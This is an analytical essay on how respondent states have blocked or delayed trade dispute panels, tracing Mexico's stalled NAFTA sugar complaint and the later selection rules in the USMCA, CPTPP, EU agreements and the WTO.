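If Mexico brought a complaint when there was no roster, the United States could block the panel in two ways. Each side had to choose panelists from the other's citizens, and the United States could veto every American Mexico proposed. It could also leave its own two seats empty, because the default rule was to fill them by lot from the Mexicans on the roster, and there was no roster to draw from. A roster would have protected Mexico against both tactics, but creating one required the consent of the United States.

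A panel could stall even with a full roster. The 15 days for choosing the other four panelists began only once there was a chair. If an unwilling respondent was chosen by lot to select the chair and selected nobody, NAFTA had no further rule. A complainant facing such a respondent therefore had an even chance of being stuck at day 20.

The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2020), a legal briefing for the US Congress, points out that NAFTA also failed to specify who should hold the draws. A respondent could therefore argue that nobody had the authority to hold them. Under the panels' rules of procedure, the respondent's own section of the NAFTA Secretariat administered the case. For a complaint against the United States, this was an office in the US Department of Commerce.

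### Mexico's sugar claim

NAFTA was to open the American sugar market to Mexico over 15 years. The award in *Cargill, Inc. v. United Mexican States*, a later claim by an American company at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, sets out the terms. For the first six years, Mexico could export up to 25,000 metric tons of its surplus a year duty-free. The limit rose to 150,000 tons in the seventh year, which began on 1 October 2000. Another paragraph allowed Mexico to exceed the limit from that year if it had produced more sugar than it consumed for two years running. Mexico had been in surplus since 1995.

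The governments disagreed about whether that paragraph still applied. American sugar growers had feared that Mexicans would switch to high-fructose corn syrup, a cheaper sweetener, and export the sugar they no longer needed. To reassure the growers, negotiators initialled a side letter in November 1993 that counted corn syrup when calculating Mexico's surplus.

The American version of the letter subtracted the syrup Mexicans consumed from the surplus and cancelled the paragraph on extra access. Mexico's version also counted the syrup Mexico produced, which made the surplus larger. Because the texts differed, Mexico argued that they had never reached an agreement and the original terms still applied.

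The answer affected a large amount of sugar. According to Mexico's *Rejoinder of the Respondent* in the Cargill case, the surplus in 2000–01 was about 650,000 tons, or 400,000 under Mexico's own version of the letter. The United States gave Mexico a quota of 116,000 tons. Mexico could sell the rest abroad only at world prices, which were little more than a third of the price in Mexico.

### Sixteen months without a panel

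Mexico requested consultations in March 1998 and a panel on 17 August 2000, after the Commission failed to settle the dispute. A month later, the Mexican section of the Secretariat asked the American section to appoint the panelists. The American section did not act. Luis de la Calle, a senior Mexican trade official at the time, testified that the head of the American section said she took instructions only from the US government.

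On 17 October Mexico proposed a chair. The United States rejected the candidate a month later and promised to suggest someone else by the last week of November, but did not. Mexico sent two reminders. In December the American official handling the matter replied that it had gone to a political level and that he no longer had authority to propose panelists.

Mexico kept asking for the panel in 2001. That August an American negotiator, Ambassador Johnson, told a Mexican delegation that he had no positive answer about it. He said his government was under a lot of pressure from the sugar sector and that it would be best to negotiate. The Mexicans warned that they would restrict corn syrup if they could not sell their sugar. On 31 December 2001, sixteen and a half months after the request for a panel, Mexico's Chamber of Deputies passed a tax on drinks made with corn syrup.

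Falls attributes the delay to repeated vetoes, but the chronology in the award records only one rejected candidate. The United States hardly needed its veto, because it could stop the case by doing nothing. The chronology also doesn't mention a draw to decide which side would select the chair, although that draw did not require a roster.

Mexico and Cargill compiled this chronology together while they were opponents, which makes it fairly reliable. But neither had much reason to present the American side, and the United States was not a party to their case.

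### The American position

In December 2004, more than four years after Mexico requested a panel, the United States described the status of the case to the WTO, where the dispute had moved. According to the WTO's *Responses and Comments by the Parties and Third Parties to Questions*, it said that the Free Trade Commission had established a panel and that the case was "presently in the panelist selection stage". It did not say that it was free to refuse a panel. It also said that the two governments had held talks as recently as March 2003, and their sugar and syrup industries in October 2004.

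According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States argued that the two sides could not apply the other selection rules without a roster. This was a sound reading of the rule on drawing panelists, which required a list of names to draw from. But it was a weaker reason for appointing nobody, because panelists only "normally" came from the roster and the two governments were free to agree on others. Mexico said that the parties had filled three earlier panels by making the appointments themselves.

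The United States also shared the duty to keep a roster. Mexico told the WTO that there was none, mainly because the United States had refused to agree to one. That is one side's account, and Canada's consent was needed too. But a government that has promised to help draw up a list is badly placed to rely on its absence. (In 1950 the United States had itself argued before the ICJ that a government could not stop an arbitration by withdrawing its arbitrator.)

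The United States might have won the sugar dispute before a panel. Its president had submitted the American version of the side letter to Congress as part of the NAFTA package, and the sugar growers had relied on it. But the United States controlled its own border and was already applying its preferred reading, so it could only lose from a ruling. The disputed limits were also due to end in October 2008, when Mexico would gain unlimited access, so each year without a panel left less time for a ruling to matter.

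### The roster from 1994 to 2009

Accounts differ on whether a roster of panelists existed. The Cargill award records a roster of 15 panelists in 1998, half the permitted number. Mexico told the WTO in 2004 that no roster had ever been established, but in 2007 it told the Cargill tribunal that this initial roster had lapsed at some point. De la Calle testified that in September 2000 Mexico had asked for a random selection "from the list of panelists".

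What stopped the sugar case depends on when the roster lapsed. If the 15 names were still valid in September 2000 and included at least two Mexicans, there were people to draw for the American-appointed seats, and the problem was the lack of a chair and of anyone willing to hold a draw. The tribunal pointed out that a partial roster would have been enough, since Article 2009 called for "up to" 30 people, and Cargill argued that Mexico could have had panelists chosen by lot. If the terms had already expired, the default rule could not have worked even with a cooperative Secretariat.

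The governments discussed improving the roster six times between March 1997 and June 2004. Their trade ministers agreed on 30 names on 24 November 2006, effective 1 December. The three-year terms ran out at the end of November 2009, and the roster lapsed. Lester, Manak and Arpas (2018), in *Access to Trade Justice*, consulted the NAFTA Secretariat about the roster's status in 2017. NAFTA therefore had a full roster for only three of its 26 years.

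Those three years partly test whether the roster was the real obstacle. In April 2008, with all 30 names in place, Mexico told the Cargill tribunal that it had kept seeking a panel since the hearing in October 2007, and that the United States had "refused to countenance the dispute's referral to a Panel". After eight years, Mexico had "reluctantly concluded" that it could not obtain justice there.

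This suggests that a roster alone could not overcome a determined refusal, as one would expect from the gaps in the rules on the chair and the draws. The test is imperfect because the two governments had settled various sweetener disputes in July 2006, and the United States may have thought there was nothing left to decide. It is also unclear from Mexico's statement whether Mexico tried to use the draw again.

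### Mexico's tax and the WTO rulings

At the end of 2001, Mexico adopted a 20% tax on soft drinks containing any sweetener other than cane sugar. Because corn syrup is only a small part of the cost of a drink, the United States calculated that the tax amounted to 400% on the syrup. The tax ended almost all American exports of corn syrup to Mexico, according to *Soft Drinks Case* by Davey and Sapir (2009).

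Mexico defended the tax as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach. NAFTA allowed a complainant to suspend trade benefits only after a panel had ruled in its favour. Mexico accepted that limit but argued that it could not apply when the respondent had prevented the panel from forming, because a respondent could otherwise break the agreement, block the panel and leave the complainant with no lawful reply.

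The United States complained to the WTO about the tax in March 2004. Mexico could not stop that panel from forming, because the WTO's Director-General can appoint the members when the parties do not agree. Mexico asked the panel to decline the case and leave the whole dispute, including the tax complaint, to a NAFTA panel. It did not contest that the tax broke the WTO's rule against favouring domestic products. If the panel took the case, Mexico argued, the tax fell under an exception for measures needed to secure compliance with laws or regulations, because it was needed to secure American compliance with NAFTA.

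In WTO's *Conclusions and Recommendation*, the panel held that it had "no discretion to decline to exercise its jurisdiction" over a case properly brought before it. It also rejected Mexico's defence, as USTR, the office of the US trade representative, reported. The Appellate Body, which heard WTO appeals at the time, also ruled against Mexico in its report of 6 March 2006, WTO's *Mexico* (2006). That ruling came just under two years after the American complaint, when Mexico's sugar case was eight years old.

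Mexico had also cited a principle from the *Chorzów Factory* case, decided by the ICJ's predecessor, to argue that the United States might lose the right to rely on WTO rules if it had broken NAFTA. Judge Read had taken a similar view in 1950, that a government should not profit from its own wrong. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the principle applied. *Soda Pop!* (2006), a post on a trade law blog, explains that applying it would have required a finding on whether the United States had complied with NAFTA, which the Appellate Body would not make.

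The WTO rulings established that a blocked NAFTA panel was no reason for a WTO panel to refuse a case and no excuse for a discriminatory tax under WTO law. They did not decide whether the United States had breached NAFTA by not appointing panelists, or which state was right about the side letter, and no tribunal of the two states ever answered either question.

Mexico might have done better to suspend its NAFTA obligations, for example by withdrawing the lower tariffs it gave American goods. *Mexico*, Roessler's comment on the case, notes that it suspended a WTO obligation instead. If Mexico had raised its tariffs on American goods only to the level that other WTO members paid, the United States would have had a weaker WTO case and would have had to rely on NAFTA, where it was withholding panelists.

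In July 2006, four months after the Appellate Body's ruling, the governments agreed to a deal on sweeteners that included ending the tax, and Mexico removed it in January 2007. The tax may have given Mexico something to trade for the deal, but the timing does not establish that. The tax also exposed Mexico to claims from the companies it had hurt.

### The investors' awards

NAFTA's Chapter 11 allowed investors from one member country to bring claims against the government of another. American corn syrup producers used it to bring three cases over Mexico's retaliatory tax. The tribunal in Cargill's case had all its members by June 2006, while Mexico still had no panelists for the dispute that had led to the tax.

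Mexico raised its countermeasures defence again. In the case brought by Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle, it argued that the tax answered two American breaches, one over access for sugar and the other over the blocked appointments (ICSID, *Award*). That tribunal awarded damages. The tribunal in the Corn Products International case rejected the defence, according to a headline listed in Investment Treaty News' *Claim by Cargill leads to another loss for Mexico* (2009), and issued its damages award in August 2009 (Whitsitt, *Claim by Corn Products International results in a sour result for Mexico*, 2009).

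A month later, the Cargill tribunal ordered Mexico to pay $77.3 million plus interest and costs. IISD, a research institute that follows such cases, called this the largest award to a successful claimant under Chapter 11. The arbitrators found three separate NAFTA violations (Peterson, 2011, *Cargill v. Mexico ruling finds three NAFTA breaches*). Two Ontario courts later upheld the damages finding, according to a Cargill court filing that italaw published.

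The results show the risk of retaliating against a government that blocks a panel. The United States had withheld the panelists, but Mexico's response first hurt private companies, which could bring their own claims. Mexico ended up paying damages, even though no panel had been able to examine the alleged breach that prompted its response.

### Why Chapter 20 fell out of use

Only three Chapter 20 panels ever issued a report. Lester and colleagues give the dates of the final reports, and the case numbers indicate the year of each request, which together give a range for how long each case took.

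| Dispute | Complainant | Request | Final report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian tariffs on American farm products | United States | 1995 | 2 December 1996 | 11 to 23 months |
| American restrictions on Mexican brooms | Mexico | 1997 | 30 January 1998 | 13 months at most |
| American restrictions on cross-border trucking | Mexico | 1998 | 6 February 2001 | 25 to 37 months |
| American restrictions on Mexican sugar | Mexico | 2000 | none | no panel formed |

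NAFTA's deadlines allowed about five months for the panel process. The chair and panelists should have been in place by day 35, the first report was due 90 days later, and the final report 30 days after that. Even on the shortest estimate, the trucking case took about five times as long. But the United States did take part in that case, and the trucking panel reported six months after Mexico had requested a separate panel on sugar, so American governments were not boycotting Chapter 20 altogether.

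After the sugar dispute, governments almost stopped using the procedure. *Mexico's View of the Problems with the NAFTA Panel Appointment Process*, a blog post from late 2018, counts 18 complaints from 1995 to mid-2000 and only four from 2001 onwards. None of the four reached a panel. Lester and colleagues also link the fall to the blocked sugar panel, but the post cautions that causation is hard to prove and that the governments may have had fewer grievances.

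The absence of later panels is, by itself, weak evidence that the block had an effect. Before the block, only three of 18 complaints, or one in six, led to a panel report. At that rate, the chance that none of the four later complaints would do so is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%. The fall in complaints is much harder to attribute to chance, because the earlier rate of more than three a year would have produced almost 60 complaints by late 2018.

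The main rival explanation is that governments preferred the WTO. The Congressional Research Service lists this preference as one reason for the small number of panels, alongside informal settlements and blocking. Article 2005 generally let the complainant choose the forum when a dispute fell under both agreements. The United States told the WTO panel that remedies there were broader than under NAFTA. It had already used the WTO successfully against Mexico's anti-dumping duties on corn syrup, requesting a panel in October 1998 and receiving a report by January 2000.

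But the WTO opened in January 1995 and was available throughout the years when governments filed the 18 NAFTA complaints, so a constant preference for it cannot explain why complaints fell so sharply after 2000. The preference could have grown as the WTO built up a record, or the early complaints could have come from initial problems putting NAFTA into practice. Either would produce some decline even without the sugar dispute.

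The two explanations also overlap. One reason to prefer the WTO was that a respondent there could not prevent a panel from forming, and the sugar dispute had just shown how valuable this was. In their 2006 softwood lumber agreement, Canada and the United States bypassed both systems and sent disputes to the London Court of International Arbitration. They evidently still wanted binding arbitration of trade disputes, but not always from the WTO.

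The WTO also could not help a complainant whose rights existed only under NAFTA. Mexico's claim to extra sugar access was one such case, as the WTO rulings confirmed. Because Chapter 20 was unreliable, governments with these claims could only negotiate or retaliate. The number of such complaints they dropped is unknown, but the blocking of panels explains any they did drop better than a preference for the WTO does.

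Jesús Seade, Mexico's chief negotiator for the incoming president in 2018, played down the problem. He said that blocking had happened "only once" and would not be frequent, though it might recur when an issue was very politicised. He had therefore been willing to leave the panel rules alone if the United States dropped its demand for a power to veto panel decisions. (The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 did add rules against blocking.)

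His count was correct, but it leaves out any complaints that governments never filed. A ruling is most useful to a complainant in a dispute like the one over sugar, where each side had a powerful domestic industry, both governments could plausibly read the text their own way, and years of talks had failed. Chapter 20 worked when the respondent was willing to appoint panelists, and in those cases the parties might not have needed a default rule.

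## How later trade agreements keep a respondent from blocking a panel

NAFTA's default rule for empty seats needed a roster, and the roster needed the consent of all three governments. Negotiators of later trade agreements have tried to remove that weakness. Falls sorts their repairs into four kinds:

- rules that create a roster even when the governments disagree about it, as in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020
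- rules that fill the seats when there is no roster, as in recent EU agreements and in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries
- selection without any roster
- an appointing authority, such as the PCA Secretary-General

Canada's and New Zealand's agreements with South Korea do not use a roster. Each side appoints one panelist and proposes three or four candidates to chair the panel. If the respondent appoints nobody, the complainant either fills the seat itself or has it filled by lot from the candidates it proposed. In that case, the chair also comes from the complainant's candidates.

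Falls finds that successful designs give the complainant control of the process, the respondent a strong reason to take part, or both. Many agreements still do neither. The American agreements with Oman and Bahrain, and Turkey's with Chile and Malaysia, have a default rule for appointing the chair but none for a panelist whom a party fails to appoint. The rosters under the US–Singapore and Canada–Costa Rica agreements require consensus and have three-year terms, as NAFTA's did.

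### The USMCA's roster

The USMCA text that the three governments signed in November 2018 kept NAFTA's requirement of consensus for the roster. Gantz (2019), in *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, warned that if nobody was on the roster, a respondent could in effect decide whether to arbitrate. The governments dropped the requirement in a December 2019 protocol. A post on a trade law blog, *The NAFTA/USMCA Panel Blocking Issue Looks Like It Has Been Fixed (Probably)* (2019), welcomed the change.

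The amended text appears in Global Affairs Canada's consolidated version of the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. Each government designates up to ten people for the roster, and the three try to agree on the whole list. If they have not agreed within a month of CUSMA taking effect, everyone they have designated goes on the roster. The roster remains in effect for at least three years or until the governments set up a new one, so on the natural reading it does not lapse. If someone leaves, the government concerned designates a replacement, who joins after a month even if the other governments object.

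The USMCA took effect on 1 July 2020, and the governments adopted a full roster of 30 names six days later. The agreement kept NAFTA's rule that each side selects citizens of the other. *The USMCA Chapter 31 Dispute Settlement Roster Is Set* (2020) points out that this rule gives a government an unusually strong interest in which of the other side's citizens are on the roster. A government that designates nobody gives up its influence over who those citizens are.

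Suppose the inspection treaty between states A and B had these rules, and B did nothing after A requested a panel. The two sides have 15 days to agree on a chair. When they fail, one side is selected by lot to choose the chair. If B does not appear for the draw, A chooses the chair from the roster, but may not choose one of its own citizens.

Each side then has 15 days to select two citizens of the other. A picks two of B's citizens from the roster. B picks nobody, so its two panelists should be drawn by lot from A's citizens on the roster. If B again fails to appear, A chooses those two panelists from the same group. The panel is complete by about day 35, and A has selected all five members.

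If B had also designated nobody, the roster might have too few names. Under the USMCA Secretariat's *Rules of Procedure for Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement)*, each side then proposes candidates for the empty seats, and if B proposes none, A chooses from its own candidates. This can take until about day 45.

B can still cause trouble in one way, but only by taking part. The USMCA still allows unlimited peremptory challenges against people who are not on the roster. A can avoid these challenges by choosing from the roster, but B can propose outsiders for its own two seats, and A must then accept them or use its veto and lose time. Falls notes that the United States, as respondent, appointed people from outside the roster in two of the first three USMCA cases. If A vetoed B's candidates until the 15 days ran out, A could argue that B had failed to select anyone and call for selection by lot,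 though the text does not settle whether it could do so.

Falls would make selection from the roster compulsory. That would end the vetoes, but the roster has only about ten citizens of each country, so a government might struggle to find two who know the subject, have no conflict of interest and are free to serve. Under an exception in the USMCA, neither side may veto an outsider if a case needs special expertise and no qualified person on the roster is available.

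### The CPTPP's fallbacks

A CPTPP panel has three members, and each side must appoint one by day 20. Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* sets out what happens if the respondent does not. The complainant fills the seat from the first of these sources that exists:

1. a list of possible panelists that the respondent has drawn up for itself
2. the roster of panel chairs, which all the governments approve by consensus
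3. three people whom the complainant nominates, one of whom is chosen by lot

Only the complainant needs to act at the last step, so the respondent cannot stop the process by leaving its own list empty or opposing the roster. But if the complainant fails to appoint its own panelist by day 20, the case lapses and the complainant has to start again.

Choosing the chair takes longer. The two governments have until day 35 to agree. The two panelists then have until day 43 to agree on someone from the roster, and until day 55 to agree on anyone whom both governments accept. If they fail, the chair is drawn by lot from the roster by day 60. If B has done nothing, A has chosen both panelists, who may well agree by day 43. If they don't, A must wait for the draw, because B will not approve anyone in the meantime.

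The agreement also lets either side ask for an independent third party to choose the chair from the roster, but both sides must sign the request. B could call for this option and then refuse to sign. At worst that should delay A by five days, since the chair must be drawn by lot by day 65 if the third party has not acted.

Falls noted that the agreement does not explain how to draw lots if the respondent stays away. Global Affairs Canada's *Rules of Procedure Under Chapter 28 (Dispute Settlement)* fill this gap. The complainant hosts the draw in its capital and gives the respondent at least five days' notice. It puts each name in a sealed envelope, and the respondent's representative takes one. If no representative comes, or the representative refuses to take an envelope, the complainant may carry out the draw alone.

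The fallbacks matter because even cooperative governments miss roster deadlines. The CPTPP allowed 180 days to set up the roster of chairs, but the CPTPP Commission's *Decision by the Commission of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific* (2019) established it on 9 October 2019, about nine months after the agreement took effect.

### Lots under EU agreements

According to Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*, the EU's agreement with Canada (CETA) gives the two sides ten working days to agree on all three panelists. If they fail, either can ask the chair of the agreement's joint committee to draw the names by lot, normally within five more working days. One name comes from a list of the complainant's candidates, one from a list of the respondent's, and one from a list of possible chairs who are nationals of neither side.

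If those lists do not exist or are too short, the draw uses the names that one or both sides have proposed for them. A complainant can therefore get a panel by proposing names, even if the respondent never has. This rule soon mattered because the joint committee should have adopted the lists at its first meeting but did not, according to an EU document published by EU Monitor. The EU's agreements with Vietnam and Ukraine contain similar rules.

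Falls was unsure whether one of the joint committee's two co-chairs could draw the names alone. The text allows it if the other co-chair was told the date, time and place of the draw and did not agree to take part within five working days of the request, so B's co-chair cannot block the panel by staying away.

In the EU's agreement with Japan, the complainant's co-chair fills the respondent's empty seat from the list of arbitrators and, if the two sides have not agreed on a chair, draws one by lot. Under the *Rules of Procedure of a Panel* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the complainant's office organises the draw and tells both co-chairs when and where it will be held. The respondent's co-chair may watch, but the draw goes ahead with whoever is present. *Decision No 2/2019 of the Joint Committee* (EU-Japan Joint Committee, 2019) shows that the two sides have had a list since August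 2019. If there were no list, the complainant's co-chair could use names that the complainant had formally proposed.

Choosing panelists by lot offers little protection if all the names come from one side. If there are no lists under CETA and A has proposed exactly three people, the draw has to select all three. The EU's agreement with Singapore avoids part of this problem by drawing the chair from former members of the WTO's Appellate Body if the roster of chairs is incomplete. Neither party controls that group, but it cannot grow unless the WTO appoints new members to the Appellate Body.

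A 2018 draft of a new EU–Mexico agreement combined two of the fixes. It had an appointing authority fill the seats and, if there was no list, allowed the use of names that only one side had notified. *Appointment of Panelists under the Modernised EU-Mexico Trade Agreement* (2018), a blog post on the draft, supports the idea but describes the wording as seemingly unfinished.

### What happens if the respondent does nothing

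The table shows how the three main designs would apply to A's complaint against B if B took no part and A acted as soon as it could. Days are counted from the request for a panel.

| Rules | Names available | Who sits on the panel | Complete by |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA | full roster | five people A chose from the roster: a chair, two citizens of A and two of B | about day 35 |
| USMCA | too few because B designated nobody | five people, with A's own candidates in any seat the roster cannot fill | about day 45 |
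| CPTPP | B's list and the roster of chairs | A's appointee, a person A chose from B's list, and a chair from the roster | day 43 if the two panelists agree, otherwise day 60 |
| CPTPP | roster of chairs only | A's appointee, a person A chose from the roster, and a chair from the roster | the same |
| CPTPP | neither | A's appointee and two people drawn from A's candidates | day 60 |
| CETA | full lists | one person drawn from each side's list and a chair drawn from the third | about day 21 |
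| CETA | A's proposals only | three people drawn from A's proposals | about day 21 |

(Falls gives 15 days for CETA, but the text counts working days, which makes about three weeks.)

B cannot stop the panel under any of these rules, but the consequences of its silence are very different. Under the USMCA, A selects every member. Under CETA with full lists, B still gets a panelist from its own list and a chair from a list it helped to approve, so it loses only the chance to influence who is chosen from those lists.

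Falls prefers the USMCA's approach for new agreements, partly because it makes staying away so unattractive. But if A has chosen all five members as a result, B can attack the ruling by telling its public that A picked its own judges, even though the USMCA requires every panelist to be independent of the governments. CETA's draw gives B less to complain about and should also be faster. However, it depends on complete lists, and without them, B fares about as badly by staying silent as it would under the USMCA.

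Falls recommends the EU's rule for old agreements without a working roster, including the American agreements with Australia and South Korea, which appeared to have no rosters in 2022. He recommends it because the governments would only have to add a sentence allowing selection by lot from the names already proposed. Both governments would still have to consent to the change, which is easier to secure before a dispute than during one.

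### How long panels have taken

The known panels have almost always taken longer to form than their agreements allowed.

| Dispute | Agreement | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian farm tariffs | NAFTA | about a month | about six months |
| American restrictions on brooms | NAFTA | about a month | about six months |
| American restrictions on trucking | NAFTA | about a month | almost 17 months |
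| Mexican rules on medicines | Mexico and three Central American states | 20 days | almost 15 months |
| South Korean labour rights | EU–South Korea | 10 to 15 days | six to seven months |
| Ukrainian ban on wood exports | EU–Ukraine | 10 to 15 days | six to seven months |
| Southern African limits on poultry | EU–Southern Africa | 25 days | nearly 20 months |
| Canadian dairy quotas, 2021 | USMCA | 35 days | 41 days |
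| American tariffs on solar products | USMCA | 35 days | 46 days |
| American rules on car parts | USMCA | 40 days | 75 days |
| Canadian dairy quotas, 2022 | CPTPP | 60 days | 99 to 128 days |

Every row except the last comes from Falls. For the CPTPP case, *First CPTPP Panel Composed* (2023) reports that New Zealand requested the panel in November 2022 and that the panel was complete on 9 March 2023.

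The USMCA panels were days or weeks late, compared with months for the older ones. The new selection rules may not explain the difference, because the respondent took part in all three USMCA cases, so the complainant never used its power to complete a panel alone. The car dispute was also unusual because Canada had joined Mexico's complaint. *USMCA Panel Composition in Autos ROO Dispute Announced* (2022) explains that this brought the rules for several complainants into use for the first time. The new rules may have encouraged the United States to cooperate, but three cases cannot show that it would have refused without them.

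Governments can be slow to appoint a panel even when they have a roster. The EU–South Korea and EU–Ukraine agreements both had one, and the original panelists in both cases came from it, yet the panels took half a year to form. In the Central American case, the lack of a roster of chairs probably did cause the delay. The governments had a list of panelists but not of chairs, so they could appoint a chair only by agreement.

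Falls also sees the active use of USMCA panels as a sign that the risk of blocking had driven governments away from NAFTA panels. That is plausible, but the WTO alternative had also become worse. Its appeals process stopped working in December 2019, seven months before the USMCA took effect, which gave governments a new reason to use regional panels regardless of how panelists were selected.

### Why complainants leave their rights unused

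Complainants could often have shortened these delays by using the default rules they already had. Falls thinks the main cause of delay in the recent EU cases was reluctance to ask the appointing authority to act.

There can be good reasons to wait. A complainant that is close to a settlement may not want to endanger it by forcing the appointment of a panel. Checking whether candidates are available and free of conflicts also takes time, and some treaty deadlines may be too short for that.

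Governments also want a say in who chairs the panel. In the EU's poultry dispute with the Southern African Customs Union, the treaty let the two party-appointed panelists choose the chair alone within 20 days. The two sides instead agreed that the panelists would suggest candidates and ask both sides for comments, which gave the customs union a chance to object. According to Falls, the treaty's procedure would have produced a chair five weeks earlier.

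NAFTA's governments never drew lots to decide who would choose a chair, although Canada and the United States had successfully used a similar procedure under their earlier trade agreement. The drawback for a complainant is that drawing lots may give the choice to the respondent, whereas continued talks might still produce a chair the complainant likes. A complainant with a strong case has less to fear from an unknown chair, but few governments can be sure their case is strong.

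Waiting does less harm if the right to use the default rule does not expire. Under CETA, A can ask for a draw at any time after the ten working days, so it can let talks continue and end them when it wants. The CPTPP also sets no final date for A to fill B's seat, whereas the law of the sea convention gives A two weeks to act.

Falls advises governments that depart from a treaty's procedure to keep the change small, put it in writing and limit it to the one dispute. A complainant should also set a date for returning to the treaty's procedure, since a respondent could otherwise prolong the new procedure indefinitely.

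### Can a respondent still block a USMCA panel?

In January 2020, before the USMCA took effect, the Congressional Research Service concluded that the agreement might still allow blocking. It had two doubts.

One doubt concerned a government that designated nobody to the roster. The agreement still allowed a complainant to request a panel, but it left the method of choosing panelists to rules of procedure that did not yet exist. The rules that the governments later adopted contain the method described above, which ends with A choosing from its own candidates, so this doubt no longer has much force.

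The other doubt was about who conducts the drawing of lots, which the USMCA, like NAFTA, does not specify. The governments' joint commission could write rules for when the roster is missing, but a respondent might argue that the commission had no power to decide who draws the lots when a roster exists. The agreement lets the complainant choose if the respondent "refuses to participate in or fails to appear for" the draw, but a respondent could claim that it had not refused anything because nobody with authority had invited it.

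The USMCA's rules of procedure weaken this argument but do not remove it. In the sugar dispute, the American section of the NAFTA Secretariat did not act on Mexico's request to appoint panelists. Under the USMCA's rules, the respondent's section still administers the case, but if it misses a deadline or cannot complete a task, the complainant's section takes over for the rest of the proceeding. But the procedure for composing a panel when the roster has too few names still does not specify who draws the lots.

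Such an objection would most likely lead to a panel whose validity the respondent disputes. A would invite B to a draw, treat B's absence as a refusal and choose the members from the roster. Those members could meet and consider B's objection, but B would have a credible legal excuse for ignoring their ruling. Mexico could not form a panel this way in 2000, because NAFTA gave it no power to choose panelists for the United States. The CPTPP and the EU–Japan agreement avoid the objection by making the complainant responsible for the draw.

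In an official statement accompanying the USMCA's implementing law, the American government said that if Canada or Mexico prevented or unreasonably delayed a panel, the United States could still enforce its rights by other means. The Congressional Research Service mentioned a WTO complaint and domestic trade law as possible routes. A smaller country has less to gain from threatening trade measures against the United States, so it depends more on getting a panel.

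### USMCA panels since 2022

As of May 2026, the USMCA Secretariat's official list of cases, *Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement) Disputes*, listed five completed panel proceedings between the governments. Two of them began after the car dispute. The United States requested a panel on Canadian dairy quotas in January 2023 and one on Mexico's restrictions on genetically engineered corn that August. Both panels had three members, which the USMCA allows if the two sides agree.

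The governments agreed on the chair in the dairy case but not in the corn case, where the United States won the draw by lot and selected Christian Häberli. The corn case is the best evidence so far on the Congressional Research Service's second doubt. Two governments in a serious dispute held the draw and the case was completed, even though the treaty does not specify who should run the draw. But Mexico evidently accepted the procedure, so the case does not show what would happen if a respondent objected.

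Panelists have been chosen by lot more often under a separate USMCA procedure for complaints about workers' rights at particular workplaces. The United States requested five of these panels against Mexico between August 2023 and December 2024. Of their 15 members, 12 were drawn by lot from standing lists, and the other three replaced people who had been chosen by lot and then resigned. The governments did not have to agree on a chair or appoint anyone themselves before these panels could form.

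The main roster also remained in place. The USMCA Secretariat's *Rosters and Lists for Dispute Settlement Panels and Committees* still lists 30 names for disputes between the governments, whereas NAFTA's full roster lapsed after three years.

The tariff disputes of 2025 and early 2026 added no panel to the Secretariat's list. As of May 2026, the latest request listed from one government against another, apart from the labour cases, was the August 2023 request about corn. The list therefore shows no refusal to appoint panelists during the tariff disputes, but this is weak evidence that no government would have refused. Every listed case has a full panel, so a request that had not yet produced one might not appear. A government may also have decided that negotiation or retaliation would work better than a ruling the United States might ignore.

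The three governments were due to hold a joint review of the whole agreement in July 2026. The selection rules described above predate that review, so a government preparing a complaint would need to check whether they have changed.

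## WTO panels and the blocked Appellate Body

The USMCA and the CPTPP stop a respondent from blocking a panel mainly by letting the complainant act alone. The WTO has relied on its Director-General to fill empty panel seats since 1995. Since December 2019, however, a respondent has been able to keep a panel's ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, because the United States blocks appointments to the Appellate Body.

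### Consensus under the GATT

The GATT's text provided for majority votes, but from 1968 its members took decisions by consensus. A respondent could therefore stop a panel by opposing it, as Falls explains. For most of the GATT's history this mattered little, because governments accepted that a complainant was entitled to a panel. More often, a respondent waited for the panel's report and, if it disliked the result, opposed the report's adoption, which left the report without legal force.

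By the late 1980s respondents were also blocking cases at the start. This happened in eight cases between May 1985 and April 1989, including Brazil's complaint about American tariffs. After the United States gave way, the two governments delayed the panel further by arguing over what it should examine.

The United States also demanded concessions in return for its consent to panels. It allowed Nicaragua a panel on American trade measures only after both sides agreed that the panel would not examine the American national security defence. In a dispute over hormone-treated beef, it put a 100% tariff on European food and refused a panel on that tariff unless the European Communities accepted a panel of technical experts on the beef. The Communities never accepted, so no panel examined the tariff.

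By 1988 most GATT members wanted to limit such blocking. They agreed on reforms in April 1989, but the text was ambiguous about whether a respondent could still refuse a panel. The WTO's rules later settled the question.

The United States had done much of the blocking itself, but it pressed hardest for the change. Johannesson and Mavroidis (2016), in *The WTO Dispute Settlement System 1995-2016*, trace this pressure to the GATT's last years, when other governments blocked panel reports, largely in farm disputes where the United States was the complainant. The United States responded by enforcing its own view of the rules under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974. In the negotiations that created the WTO, it offered to stop acting alone in return for strict deadlines and an end to the respondent's veto.

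### How a WTO panel gets its members

All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which normally decides by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if no member at the meeting formally objects. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* reverses this for panels, a rule called negative consensus. The body must establish a panel by the second meeting at which the complainant's request is on the agenda, unless every member agrees not to. Since "every member" includes the complainant, a respondent cannot then block a panel that the complainant still wants.

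Brazil is now using this rule against the United States. On 24 November 2026 it asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its products, which resulted from Section 301 investigations. The United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). In 1988 it could have kept objecting for as long as it could stand the criticism, but now it can block the request only once.

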